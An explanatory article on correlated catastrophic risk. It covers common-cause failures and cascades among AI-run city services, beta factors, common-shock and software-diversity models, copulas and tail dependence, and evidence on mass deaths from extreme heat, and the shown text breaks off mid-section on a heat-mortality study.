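# Correlated catastrophic risk: how one shared failure can disable AI-run systems that are each safe alone

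## What it means for safe systems to fail together

Correlated catastrophic risk is the risk that several systems, each safe by its own tests, fail at the same time and that the joint failure kills people on a large scale. Reliability engineers and disaster researchers have studied such failures for decades. AI widens the problem because utilities, hospitals and weather services are adopting it in their daily operations, and they often rely on the same electricity, data centres and AI models, and on the same few specialists. Each of these is a shared dependency, which is something that several systems need in order to work.

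Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if the systems were independent. If two machines each break down on one day in a thousand and are independent, they should break down together on about one day in a million. If they break down together every few years, something connects them. Testing each machine separately, however carefully, will not reveal the connection.

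### A city in a heatwave

Suppose a heatwave settles over a city for two weeks. Three of the city's services are AI-run, meaning that AI makes or carries out operating decisions in them. One dispatches the electricity grid, choosing which power plants and batteries supply the city from minute to minute. Another does triage in the hospitals, sorting new patients by urgency. The third issues weather warnings. Each has a backup that passed its last test: a spare server for dispatch, a paper protocol for the triage nurses, and an on-call forecaster for the weather service. On the ninth day, all three services are down and their backups have failed, which could happen in more than one way.

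In one version, all three programs run in the same data centre. The afternoon is too hot for the cooling plant to keep up, and the operator shuts the servers down to protect them. The spare dispatch server is in the same building. The forecaster has heatstroke, and so many nurses are ill or looking after relatives that too few are left to work from paper. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or defect directly disables several systems.

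In another version, the data centre keeps working and only the dispatch system goes wrong. It underestimates the evening demand for air conditioning, a substation trips, and the hospital district loses power. Generators keep the wards lit, but nobody connected them to the network equipment that the triage software needs. The mobile phone masts' batteries run out, so the warnings reach no one. Engineers call this a cascade, because one system's failure causes the next.

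Systems can also fail at the same time by coincidence. Heat might bring down dispatch on the same afternoon that a supplier lets the triage software's security certificate lapse, while the warning service is offline for maintenance. Because nothing links the three events, this does not count as a correlated failure, although the effect on an ambulance driver would be the same.

*Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page by ALLFED, an organisation that plans for global food disasters, gives real examples of disasters that occur together. An earthquake that sets off a tsunami is a cascade. The locust swarms that hit parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia during the spread of COVID-19 seem to have been a coincidence, since neither caused the other. Even so, ALLFED judges that the two together, with workers unable to move during lockdowns, strained food supplies far more than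 either might have alone.

The distinction matters mainly because each type of failure needs a different remedy. A second spare server protects well against coincidental failures but does little against heat unless it is kept somewhere cooler. A battery on the hospital's network equipment would have stopped the cascade at that point, but it would not have helped the overheated data centre. Most real disasters mix the types. An apparent coincidence may also have a common cause, such as every supplier booking maintenance for the same quiet month.

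### Hazards, spares and layers

The heatwave in this story is the hazard, the event or process that can cause harm. Vulnerability is the set of properties that determine how much harm a hazard does. The city's vulnerabilities are its single data centre, unpowered network equipment and thin staffing. The same fourteen days of heat would do less damage to a city without these weaknesses.

Redundancy means having a spare that can do the same job if the first system fails. Defence in depth is broader and means having several layers of protection, all of which must fail before harm occurs. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, says the term has escaped precise definition, although the US nuclear regulator has had a definition since about 1998, based on successive measures that prevent accidents or lessen their effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency says the levels of defence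 must each be effective independently of the others, in wording reproduced in course material from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste. Without that independence, a single failure can defeat several layers at once.

### How much control the AI has

"AI-run" covers three degrees of control. At the lowest, AI advises and a person decides. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that power companies already use AI this way to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes the case of Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility that is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google. Advice can create dependence too. The same collection reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in "growing dependency". One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had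 read or done, or why.

At the middle degree, AI prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. Public examples from the grid are hard to identify. The nearest is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes as funding tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Such tools could only give advice, or they could also propose switching actions for approval. The funding does not show that any grid is being run with them.

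At the highest degree of autonomy, AI acts alone. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes AI turning buildings and storage batteries into autonomous energy managers. This describes a broad trend, and managing one building's battery is a much smaller task than dispatching power for a city. Driverless taxis are a more familiar example outside the power sector.

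If its dispatch system acts without approval, the imaginary city is therefore ahead of documented practice in grid control. But systems can fail together without that much autonomy. If ten utilities rely on the same model and it forecasts too little demand, they will all be short of power on the same evening, even when a person approves every decision.

### One hundred ladders

People usually connect systems in ways that let them fail together because the connection makes each system safer. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) illustrates this with 100 ladders, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, about ten will fall. The chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, which is about 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller than the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the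 known universe.

If the ladders are tied together, the other 99 hold any ladder that starts to slip, so each one is much less likely to fall. But if the bundle falls, all 100 ladders fall with it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say only that the chance of this is no longer negligible, so this example uses an invented figure of once in 1,000 trials. Each ladder is then a hundred times less likely to fall than before, and the average number of fallen ladders per trial drops from 10 to 0.1. However, the chance of losing all 100 rises from 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> to 1 in 1,000.

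An inspector who tests ladders one at a time will approve of roping them together. Someone who watches the whole bundle through 100 trials probably will too, because there is a 90% chance that nothing falls. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make the same point in statistical terms. Independent parts produce thin-tailed outcomes, in which extremes almost never occur. For example, nobody on record has been more than twice the average human height. Interdependent parts can produce fat-tailed outcomes, in which extremes are rare but do occur. Some people, for instance, have more than a million times the average wealth. A short record from a fat-tailed system may contain no extreme events, and standard methods will then greatly underestimate the danger.

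In the ladder example, a link lowers small risks and raises a large one, but other links may not. Much depends on how tightly the link couples the parts and whether somebody can disconnect them in time.

### Where the idea comes from

Nuclear engineers encountered the problem early because they relied heavily on backup equipment. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review in *Nuclear Safety*, traces it to the first use of redundancy and calls such failures the product of a "supersafe philosophy", in which designers add equipment for safety and the added complexity creates new ways for everything to fail at once.

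Treating linked failures as independent can make a risk estimate far too low. In the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission hired a contractor to estimate the odds of a catastrophic reactor accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the US nuclear regulator, recounts that the answer came out between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission saw that this was impossibly optimistic and attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both of them incorrectly. Multiplying the pumps' failure rates as though they were independent would underestimate the chance of losing both.

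A larger study, WASH-1400, followed in 1975 and traced accidents through chains of component failures. It estimated that accidents were more frequent than experts had expected, but that most were less harmful than many people had feared. It listed station blackout, in which a plant loses both the outside grid and its own emergency power, among the important accident sequences. The regulator did not issue a rule on blackouts until 1988. Reviewers of WASH-1400 complained that it had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, all of which can affect several safety systems at once.

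Evidence has accumulated slowly since then. An international database collects common-cause failures from countries that operate 202 reactor units, close to half the world's total. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,197 events in it. In 173 of them, every redundant component failed together. Human actions in design or operation were the main causes of these complete failures, ahead of manufacturing faults. Only ten events so far involved digital control equipment, five of them complete failures. That is too few for a reliable rate, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who plans to back up software with other software.

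Economists studying banking arrived at a related idea, systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole financial system fails rather than one bank within it. Before 2008, banks packaged mortgages into securities and sold them, which spread the risk of default across the world and left many institutions with similar balance sheets. When borrowers defaulted, nobody could tell which institutions were sound, and banks stopped dealing with one another. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam list this kind of financial interconnection as a real-world counterpart of the tied ladders.

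Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) extended the idea beyond finance in *Synchronous failure*. They object to calling crises that arrive together a "perfect storm", because the phrase implies that the crises coincide by chance. In their account, stress builds slowly inside a system until the system can no longer cope, several stresses combine and sometimes multiply one another, and the resulting breakdown spreads through tightly connected networks. A crisis usually involves more than one of these processes.

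Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is again the 2008 crisis, this time with oil included. Crude rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June, and in June American petrol passed $4 a gallon. They propose that this pushed people in distant suburbs, with long commutes and weak finances, into default on their mortgages. On that reading, an energy crisis helped to set off a financial one, and the timing was no coincidence. They also concede that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crash, and the case for synchrony is weaker if the petrol price was a minor factor. The long-term links they describe, such as cheap credit increasing the demand for oil, do not depend on the petrol price having helped to trigger the crash.

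### From local failure to global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of catastrophic loss of life worldwide. A common threshold is the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today means over 800 million people. That is about 80,000 times the death toll of a heatwave that kills 10,000 people in one city. Anyone who argues that a local disaster like this could lead to a global catastrophe has to explain how the death toll would grow so much.

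Arnscheidt et al. (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, offer a framework for such explanations. Much earlier work, they say, equated risk with hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and wars. They add vulnerability and two further elements, including amplification, the process by which a hazard leads to a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. A small-scale example is the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They picture the world as a ball resting in a valley, with a hazard pushing it. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push over the ridge starts a descent that continues without the hazard. The shape of the ground represents vulnerability, and the rolling represents amplification.

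The remaining element is latent risk, which people create now but which becomes active only under later conditions. Arnscheidt et al. give the example of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The danger is dormant while the spraying continues, but the planet would warm very fast if it suddenly stopped. The city's paper triage protocol could hide a similar risk. If nurses stop practising it because the software works so well, their lack of practice will matter only once the software is unavailable.

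Three trends, in the view of Arnscheidt et al., are making the world more vulnerable:

- Interconnection is growing. Air passengers, for instance, doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps a new disease to travel.
- Diversity is shrinking. Food production leans on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries, so there are fewer alternatives if one of them fails.
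- People rely more on advanced technology, and on organisations too complex for any one person to understand. Older methods disappear along the way, and it may be impossible to bring them back quickly.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues had named the first two trends a decade earlier, and their third was the growing scale of human activity. Arnscheidt et al. accept that their own three trends bring large benefits and probably protect against small shocks, much as the rope protects a single ladder. Their claim that the trends also make a global catastrophe more likely is a reasoned judgement. The passenger figures measure connection, and nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk comes with it.

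AI can strengthen all three trends at once. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many tasks. A small defect in one such model can affect every service built on it, so services that seem separate may fail together. They also describe a possible loop in which AI controls the water system that cools the data centres it runs on, so that a single fault could spread far beyond the water system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a local shock could set off failures among automated systems so large that people could not recover.

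## How dependence changes the chance of joint failure

Suppose three safeguards protect a hospital's power supply, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a shared cause can disable all three, even rarely, the chance is much higher.

### Adding a beta factor

The simplest correction uses a beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its spares. Suppose β is 5%. Of every 100 failures of one safeguard, 95 then have a cause that affects only that safeguard, and five have a cause that disables all three. If p is the chance that a given safeguard fails, then

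joint failure ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The chance that a shared cause disables all three safeguards is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The chance that all three fail from separate causes is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the figure for independent safeguards.

Almost all of the risk now comes from the first term, which adding safeguards does not reduce. With only two safeguards, the chance of joint failure would be about 1 in 1,700, so the third barely helps, and a fourth would make no visible difference. If failures were independent, each extra safeguard would cut the risk a hundredfold. Reducing β works much better, and at β = 1% the chance of joint failure falls to about 1 in 10,000.

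By the same formula, a β of 0.01%, meaning that one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, doubles the one-in-a-million figure. An engineer who quotes that figure is therefore assuming that shared causes are even rarer than this.

### Where beta factors come from

Most beta factors come from counting past failures. Suppose the records for a fleet of paired pumps contain 100 failure events, and in two of them both pumps of a pair failed. The other 98 are single failures, so each position in the pair has an average of 49 single failures plus the two double ones. Two of those 51 failures had a shared cause, so β is about 4%.

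A single β is too crude for larger groups because it implies that every shared failure disables the whole group. A shared failure may disable only two pumps out of three. Nuclear analysts often use alpha factors instead, which give the share of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give such figures for US reactors in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of the failure events are double failures. Among events with an environmental cause, the share is about 3.5%. By the counting method above, these shares correspond to β values of roughly 2% and 7%. For some equipment, the environmental figure is up to 16 times the general one. Environmental causes include abnormal temperatures, fire, vibration and debris, so a β averaged over all causes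 may be much too low for a very hot week.

The chance of joint failure also depends on the type of component. Analysts had been using the same generic starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, as for pumps and generators. Ma and colleagues found that the estimates should be two to three times higher for strainers and 40–70% lower for pumps and generators.

Data on common-cause failures are also becoming sparse. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, a period one year shorter. Complete failures fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good news for reactor safety, but Ma and colleagues count it among the biggest problems for future estimates. With only two complete failures in 2017–2020, the underlying average for a four-year period could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

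When no failure records exist, engineers may score a design on a checklist, with questions such as whether the spares are in separate rooms, and convert the score into a β. The result is largely a judgement. Anyone estimating β for an AI dispatch system and its spare would also have to rely on judgement, perhaps more heavily, because the checklists predate such systems.

If analysts know what the systems share, they can include it directly in the calculation. Ma and colleagues recommend that risk models explicitly show this dependency for digital control systems that operate many pumps and valves, because the failure of such a controller disables everything it operates.

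### A year of extreme heat

A common-shock model describes how an outside event can make several systems fail together. It assigns a probability to the event and two failure probabilities to each system, one for when the event occurs and one for when it does not.

This example uses the city's three services again: grid dispatch, hospital triage and weather warnings. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Any year has a 1% chance of extreme heat. Each service has a 50% chance of failing in a year with extreme heat and a 0.1% chance in any other year.

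Each service fails in about 0.6% of years (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599). Someone who knew only this figure and assumed the failures were independent would cube it and expect all three services to fail together in about 2 years out of 10 million. The true chance is 0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.001³, which is about 0.00125, or 1 in 800. The estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of about 5,800.

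| Services that fail in a year | Years out of 10,000, if independent | Years out of 10,000, with shared heat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,821 | 9,883 |
| One | 178 | 67 |
| Two | 1 | 38 |
| All three | 0.002 | 12.5 |

Shared heat also makes a failure in one system evidence that the others are more likely to fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of a dispatch failure would be 0.6% whether or not triage had failed. With shared heat, the chance rises to 42% when triage has failed, because that failure is strong evidence of a hot year. A backup plan that relies on dispatch when triage is down would therefore be used mostly in hot years, when dispatch is also most likely to fail.

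Making the services more reliable in ordinary years has almost no effect on the chance of losing all three. If engineers cut each service's failure rate in those years from 0.001 to 0.0001, the chance stays at 1 in 800. Halving the failure rate in extreme heat instead lowers it to 1 in 6,400. Making just one service unaffected by heat, so that its failure rate is always one year in a thousand, lowers it to about 1 in 400,000. Adding a fourth service with the same weakness to the original three would only lower the chance of losing them all to 1 in 1,600.

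The model is optimistic in assuming that, within a hot year, the three services still fail independently, like three tossed coins. If they all depended on one overloaded cooling plant, they would fail together whenever it did, and the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 200.

No single beta factor can reproduce these results. β would have to be about 42% to match the chance that two given services fail together, but about 21% to match the chance that all three do. An analyst who set β from pairs of systems would therefore overestimate the chance of a triple failure here, while one who set it from ordinary years would greatly underestimate it.

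### When all must fail, and when one is enough

Shared heat makes joint failure far more likely, but it lowers the chance that at least one service fails in a given year from about 1.8% to 1.2%. The average number of failures is the same in both columns of the table, about 180 in 10,000 years. With shared heat, more of them happen in the same few years, which leaves more years with none.

Dependence can help or harm, depending on how many systems must fail before people get hurt. An elderly man in a hot flat may be safe if a warning reaches him in time, his air conditioner has power, or a hospital can treat him. He dies only if all three fail. Dependence greatly weakens this kind of layered protection, which is called defence in depth.

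An emergency call, by contrast, needs a working phone network, working dispatch software and an open ward, and losing any one of them can stop the patient getting care. Here dependence reduces the number of years in which something goes wrong. An operator who moved all three onto the same infrastructure could truthfully report fewer years with an outage.

Many services fall between these cases. If the city can cope with losing any one service but not two, shared heat raises the chance that it cannot cope in a given year from about 1 in 9,300 to 1 in 200.

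Counting bad years also ignores how bad each one is. Suppose each failed service causes ten deaths, regardless of whether the others fail. Over 10,000 years, the toll is about 1,800 with or without dependence. But services often cover for one another, so the harm may grow much faster than the number of failures. If one failure causes 10 deaths, two cause 100 and three cause 1,000, the toll is about 1,900 if failures are independent and 16,900 with shared heat. Most of the deaths with shared heat occur in the dozen or so years when all three services fail. So even where one failure is enough to do harm, dependence can reduce the number of bad years while causing many more deaths.

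### Inputs that every program finds hard

Software needs separate treatment because it does not wear out. A fault that makes a program fail on a certain input will make every copy fail on that input, so an identical copy offers little protection. Engineers have tried to solve this by having separate teams each write a version of the program, then running the versions side by side. They hoped that different people would make different mistakes, so the versions would fail independently.

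Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why this hope is unrealistic, even if the teams never speak to one another. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) stand for the difficulty of input x, defined as the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. On that particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

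chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless all inputs are equally hard, the variance is positive, and two independently written programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee compare joint failure to tossing two similar coins under changing conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

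The gap is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One input occurs 99% of the time, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 30,000 uses, but the formula gives 0.37%, or about once in 270.

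The same formula applies to the three city services, with years in place of inputs. A year of extreme heat corresponds to an input on which all the systems are more likely to fail. The square of the mean failure rate is 0.000036, and the variance is 0.002465. Their sum is 0.0025, so any two of the services both fail in 1 year out of 400.

A low failure rate is therefore no evidence that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 uses. They assume that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If a system takes a majority vote among its versions and must fail less than once in a billion uses, five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed with the assumed variation in difficulty across inputs.

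Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable. On an input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions are more reliable than any other number. In another, which they consider unlikely in practice, a single program is more reliable than any vote.

Eckhardt and Lee had to assume these spreads of difficulty because nobody had measured them. Their result also describes an average over all the pairs that teams might produce. A particular pair can do much better, and two programs with faults on entirely different inputs never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues add that the variance can rarely be estimated for a new project, since that would require many independently written versions. Experiments support the direction of the effect. Most recently, Ron,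 Baudry and Monperrus counted 429 coincident failures among programs written by AI coding agents, where independence predicted about 115 (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026).

Littlewood and colleagues also describe how to avoid this result, using an approach Littlewood had worked out earlier with Miller. If the teams use deliberately different methods, an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula, and it measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two versions would fail together less often than independent ones. Outside software, a cooling plant that fails only in extreme heat and a generator that fails only in extreme cold would be such a pair.

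### Why a correlation coefficient can miss extremes

The usual single-number measure of dependence is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could describe software failures, because the chance of a joint failure probably differs from input to input. The coefficient averages over all conditions, but the rare ones may matter most.

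In the heat example, the failures of any two services have a correlation of about 0.41 over the very long run. But the correlation is zero in years without extreme heat, and there is a 60% chance that a 50-year record contains no year of extreme heat. An analyst with such a record could do everything correctly and still conclude that the services were independent.

A longer record would not completely solve the problem, because two pairs of quantities can have the same correlation but differ greatly in how often their extremes coincide. Statisticians measure this difference with the tail-dependence coefficient. When one quantity exceeds a level that it passes only once in 100 years, there is some probability that the other passes its own once-in-100-years level in the same year. The coefficient is the value that this probability approaches as the levels become more extreme. If it is zero,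 the most extreme values of the two quantities almost never occur together.

A copula is a formula that joins the separate probability distributions of several quantities into a joint one. The widely used Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the bell curve. Suppose it links the peak load on the city's grid with the peak demand for hospital beds, with a correlation of 0.5. In a year when the grid load reaches a one-in-10 level, there is about a 32% chance that bed demand does too. That chance falls to about 13% at the one-in-100 level and about 5% at the one-in-1,000 level. It approaches zero at still more extreme levels, so in this model the two peaks behave more and more as though they were unrelated.

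The Student *t* copula is a close relative with fatter tails. With the same correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, which makes the tails fairly fat, the probability that one variable is extreme when the other is extreme is about 29% at the one-in-100 level, and it never falls below 25% at more extreme levels. A scatter plot of the two models' results would look much the same near the middle, but at the one-in-1,000 level the *t* copula makes a double extreme about five times as likely.

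Before 2008, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate how many loans would default together. Defaults depend on the wider economy, and many borrowers fail at once in a severe recession, but in the model the dependence between defaults fades under such extreme conditions. A modeller can compensate by setting the correlation higher, but a value that fits bad years may be too high for normal ones. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had already warned in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (1999) that correlation suits risks that follow a bell curve or certain related distributions, and that people make mistakes when they assume other risks behave the same way.

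The tail-dependence coefficient is harder to estimate than correlation because it concerns events that have hardly ever happened. A century of data contains, on average, one year above the one-in-100 level, so analysts have to extrapolate from less extreme years. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, compare several ways of doing this in simulations, and each has drawbacks. The choice between the Gaussian and the *t* copula is therefore partly a judgement about what extreme years are like. Knowledge of a physical shared cause, such as a common cooling plant, may be better evidence than the data.

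Very small correlations can also matter if there are many systems. Cooke, Kousky and Joe call them micro correlations and show that they grow when people add risks together. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 AI-run clinics, and the failures of any two clinics have a correlation of only 0.01. The two regions' total numbers of failures then have a correlation of about 0.91, so neither region can count on the other for help. Yet someone who compared just two clinics would need nearly 40,000 observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Adding risks together can also strengthen tail dependence, although Cooke and colleagues say the conditions for this are not well understood.

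## Extreme heat as a cause of mass death

The city in the earlier examples had an invented 1% chance of extreme heat each year. Real heatwaves already cause mass-mortality events, which kill thousands of people or more in a short time. *Mortality impacts of the most extreme heat events* (Matthews, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 heat events since 2000 that killed at least 1,000 people each and more than 260,000 in total. Three of them, in Europe in 2003, Russia in 2010 and Europe again in 2022, caused almost three-quarters of those deaths. No African heatwave is on the list, probably because few African countries record heat deaths well.

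### How heat kills

The human body constantly produces heat and has to lose it to stay at about 37°C. Blood carries the heat to the skin, which passes it to the air as long as the air is cooler. Sweat removes more heat as it evaporates. Once the air is hotter than the skin, at roughly 35°C, the air warms the body and sweat has to do nearly all the cooling. Sunshine and physical work add to the heat the body must lose.

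If the body cannot lose heat fast enough, its core temperature rises. At about 42°C, proteins and cells start to break down, and even a short time at that temperature is likely to be fatal. But most people who die in heatwaves never get that hot. Keeping cool strains the heart, which works harder to push blood to the skin, and the kidneys, which need the fluid lost in sweat. Someone with heart disease can die of this strain in weather that a healthy person would find only unpleasant, which is why most of the dead are old or already ill.

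### The disputed 35°C limit

Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so temperature alone does not show how dangerous the weather is. Wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, is the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce, as measured by a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It equals the ordinary air temperature when the air is saturated and is much lower when the air is dry.

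In 2010 Sherwood and Huber argued that nobody could survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Even a resting person covered in sweat could not cool their skin below 35°C, so the heat they produced would stay inside them. According to *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, the theory implies that their core temperature would reach 43°C, at which death is almost certain, in about three hours, and 48–50°C in six. Yet researchers usually took the limit to mean death after six hours.

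The theory also assumes that people can sweat as much as they need. In very hot, dry air they cannot, so they may overheat at a low wet-bulb temperature. Researchers have tested this by putting volunteers in climate chambers and finding the conditions, called uncompensable, in which core temperature starts to climb steadily. In their review, Matthews and colleagues put the limit for healthy people doing light activity indoors at wet-bulb temperatures of about 25–31°C for young adults and 23–29°C for those over 65. The lower figures apply to drier air.

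Uncompensable heat is not always fatal, because core temperature may settle slightly above normal just beyond the limit. Researchers calculate the fatal level with models of the body, since testing it on volunteers would be unethical. The review gives a fatal limit for six hours of exposure of 23–34°C for young adults and 20–34°C for older ones, depending on humidity.

Records of real heatwaves also suggest that a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C is too high to use as a warning level. *Reclassifying lethal heat* found that none of the lethal heatwaves in its catalogue exceeded 35°C, and 56.5% stayed below 25°C. In Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring*, Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick describes applying a model of the body to six past heatwaves, all of which passed the modelled fatal limit for older people in direct sun. In Phoenix, Arizona, in 2023, the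 air reached 46.7°C but the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 24.3°C. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that there were periods in Phoenix, and in Larkana, Pakistan, in 2015, when shade would not have saved people over 65.

These modelled limits may be too pessimistic for people used to heat. Between 1994 and 2023, conditions on nearly 2% of the world's land exceeded the six-hour fatal limit for older adults, mostly in North Africa, around the Persian Gulf and on the plains of northern India and Pakistan. Yet records show few mass deaths there. Matthews and colleagues suggest that authorities missed the deaths, that people found ways to keep cool, or that limits measured on North American volunteers do not apply there.

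More than 1,300 people died during the 2024 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Their deaths are unusually clear evidence because researchers knew roughly what conditions the pilgrims faced. *Humid heat exceeds human tolerance limits and causes mass mortality* (Matthews, Ramsay and colleagues, 2024) found that it was too hot and humid for older adults to keep their body temperature stable during four periods of at least six hours, and for younger adults during two hours on 18 June. Many pilgrims were also walking in full sun, and some had no permit for the air-conditioned shelters, so the deaths don't show what the same heat would do to people resting in the shade.

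### Long heatwaves and hot nights

A cool night gives the body time to recover. Arizona State University's *It's time to prepare for deadlier heat waves* (2026) explains that hot nights prevent this, especially for people without cooling at home, and that cities cool less at night than the countryside. *Mortality risk associated with heatwave exposure*, a study of one district of Chongqing, China, compared heatwaves defined by hot days, hot nights or both. Depending on the definition, the odds of dying were up to 13% higher in hot-day heatwaves, up to 27% higher in hot-night heatwaves, and up to 32% higher when both days and nights were hot.

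Buildings also store heat, and many of the people who died in France in August 2003 lived in small, badly ventilated flats directly under zinc roofs. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* (Callahan, Trok and colleagues, 2025) used French records from 1980 to 2002 to measure the effect of consecutive hot days. A day averaging 30°C raised deaths by 76% if the day before averaged 20°C, but by 136% if the day before also averaged 30°C.

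A standard model, which ignores the order of hot days, predicted 7,222 deaths for August 2003 from the earlier data. The actual excess, meaning deaths above the number expected for the time of year, was about 15,900. A model that allowed for consecutive hot days predicted 14,957.

That model still predicted too few deaths on 12 and 13 August, at the peak. Callahan and colleagues suggest that hospitals were overwhelmed, with many staff away on holiday, and that ozone pollution may have contributed. If hospitals were overwhelmed, some of the unpredicted deaths came from two protections failing together, which a curve based on milder years cannot predict.

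Other researchers have found little extra effect from consecutive hot days, and in France the effect shrank after 2003. The French result may not apply everywhere, but it shows that a model fitted to ordinary summers can badly underestimate an extreme one.

### The summer of 2026 in Europe

The summer of 2026 was the hottest on record in western Europe. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August, with an uncertainty range of 46,026 to 53,878. About 22,500 of them were 85 or older. Almost a third of the deaths occurred in the fortnight from 17 June to 1 July.

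This is an estimate because doctors rarely give heat as the main cause of death on a certificate, as Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*. Barnes and colleagues started from curves that relate daily temperature to the risk of death in each age group, fitted to records from 2000 to 2019. They combined these with each city's population, usual death rate and 2026 temperatures. They then estimated how much human-caused warming had raised the temperature in each city, subtracted that amount and repeated the calculation. This gave about 32,600 fewer deaths, so they attribute 65% of the toll to warming, with a range of 53–73%.

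The figure covers only the cities studied, which have about 173 million residents, just under 40% of the population of the 30 countries included. Scaling up in proportion would give about 126,000 deaths, but this would assume that heat is as deadly in villages as in cities, which are often hotter. Barnes and colleagues say their results do not directly give the wider total. For the week of 22–28 June, a separate rapid report estimated 20,390 heat deaths across Europe, compared with 9,585 in the cities Barnes's team studied.

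Official figures are broadly consistent with the estimate. Germany's public health institute, for example, put the country's heat deaths at 16,000 between April and early September. The model may underestimate deaths in June because it doesn't account for humidity, hot nights or people not yet being used to the heat. It also leaves out any change in vulnerability since 2019, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

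Barnes and colleagues estimate about 45,500 deaths for 2026, 29,500 for 2022 and 28,500 for 2003, using the same method and population figures for every year. This makes the comparison more reliable than one between published totals, which depend heavily on the method. Published totals for 2003 range from "more than 20,000" deaths across Europe to about 72,000.

### The weather of August 2003 in a warmer climate

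*Increasing risk of mass human heat mortality if historical weather patterns recur* (2025), another paper by Callahan's team, estimates how many people would die if the weather behind past heatwaves returned today. The team studied five European heatwaves between 1994 and 2023. They used a machine-learning model to keep each heatwave's weather pattern the same, such as a stalled area of high pressure over dry soil, while changing the global average temperature. They used records for 924 regions of Europe to estimate the deaths.

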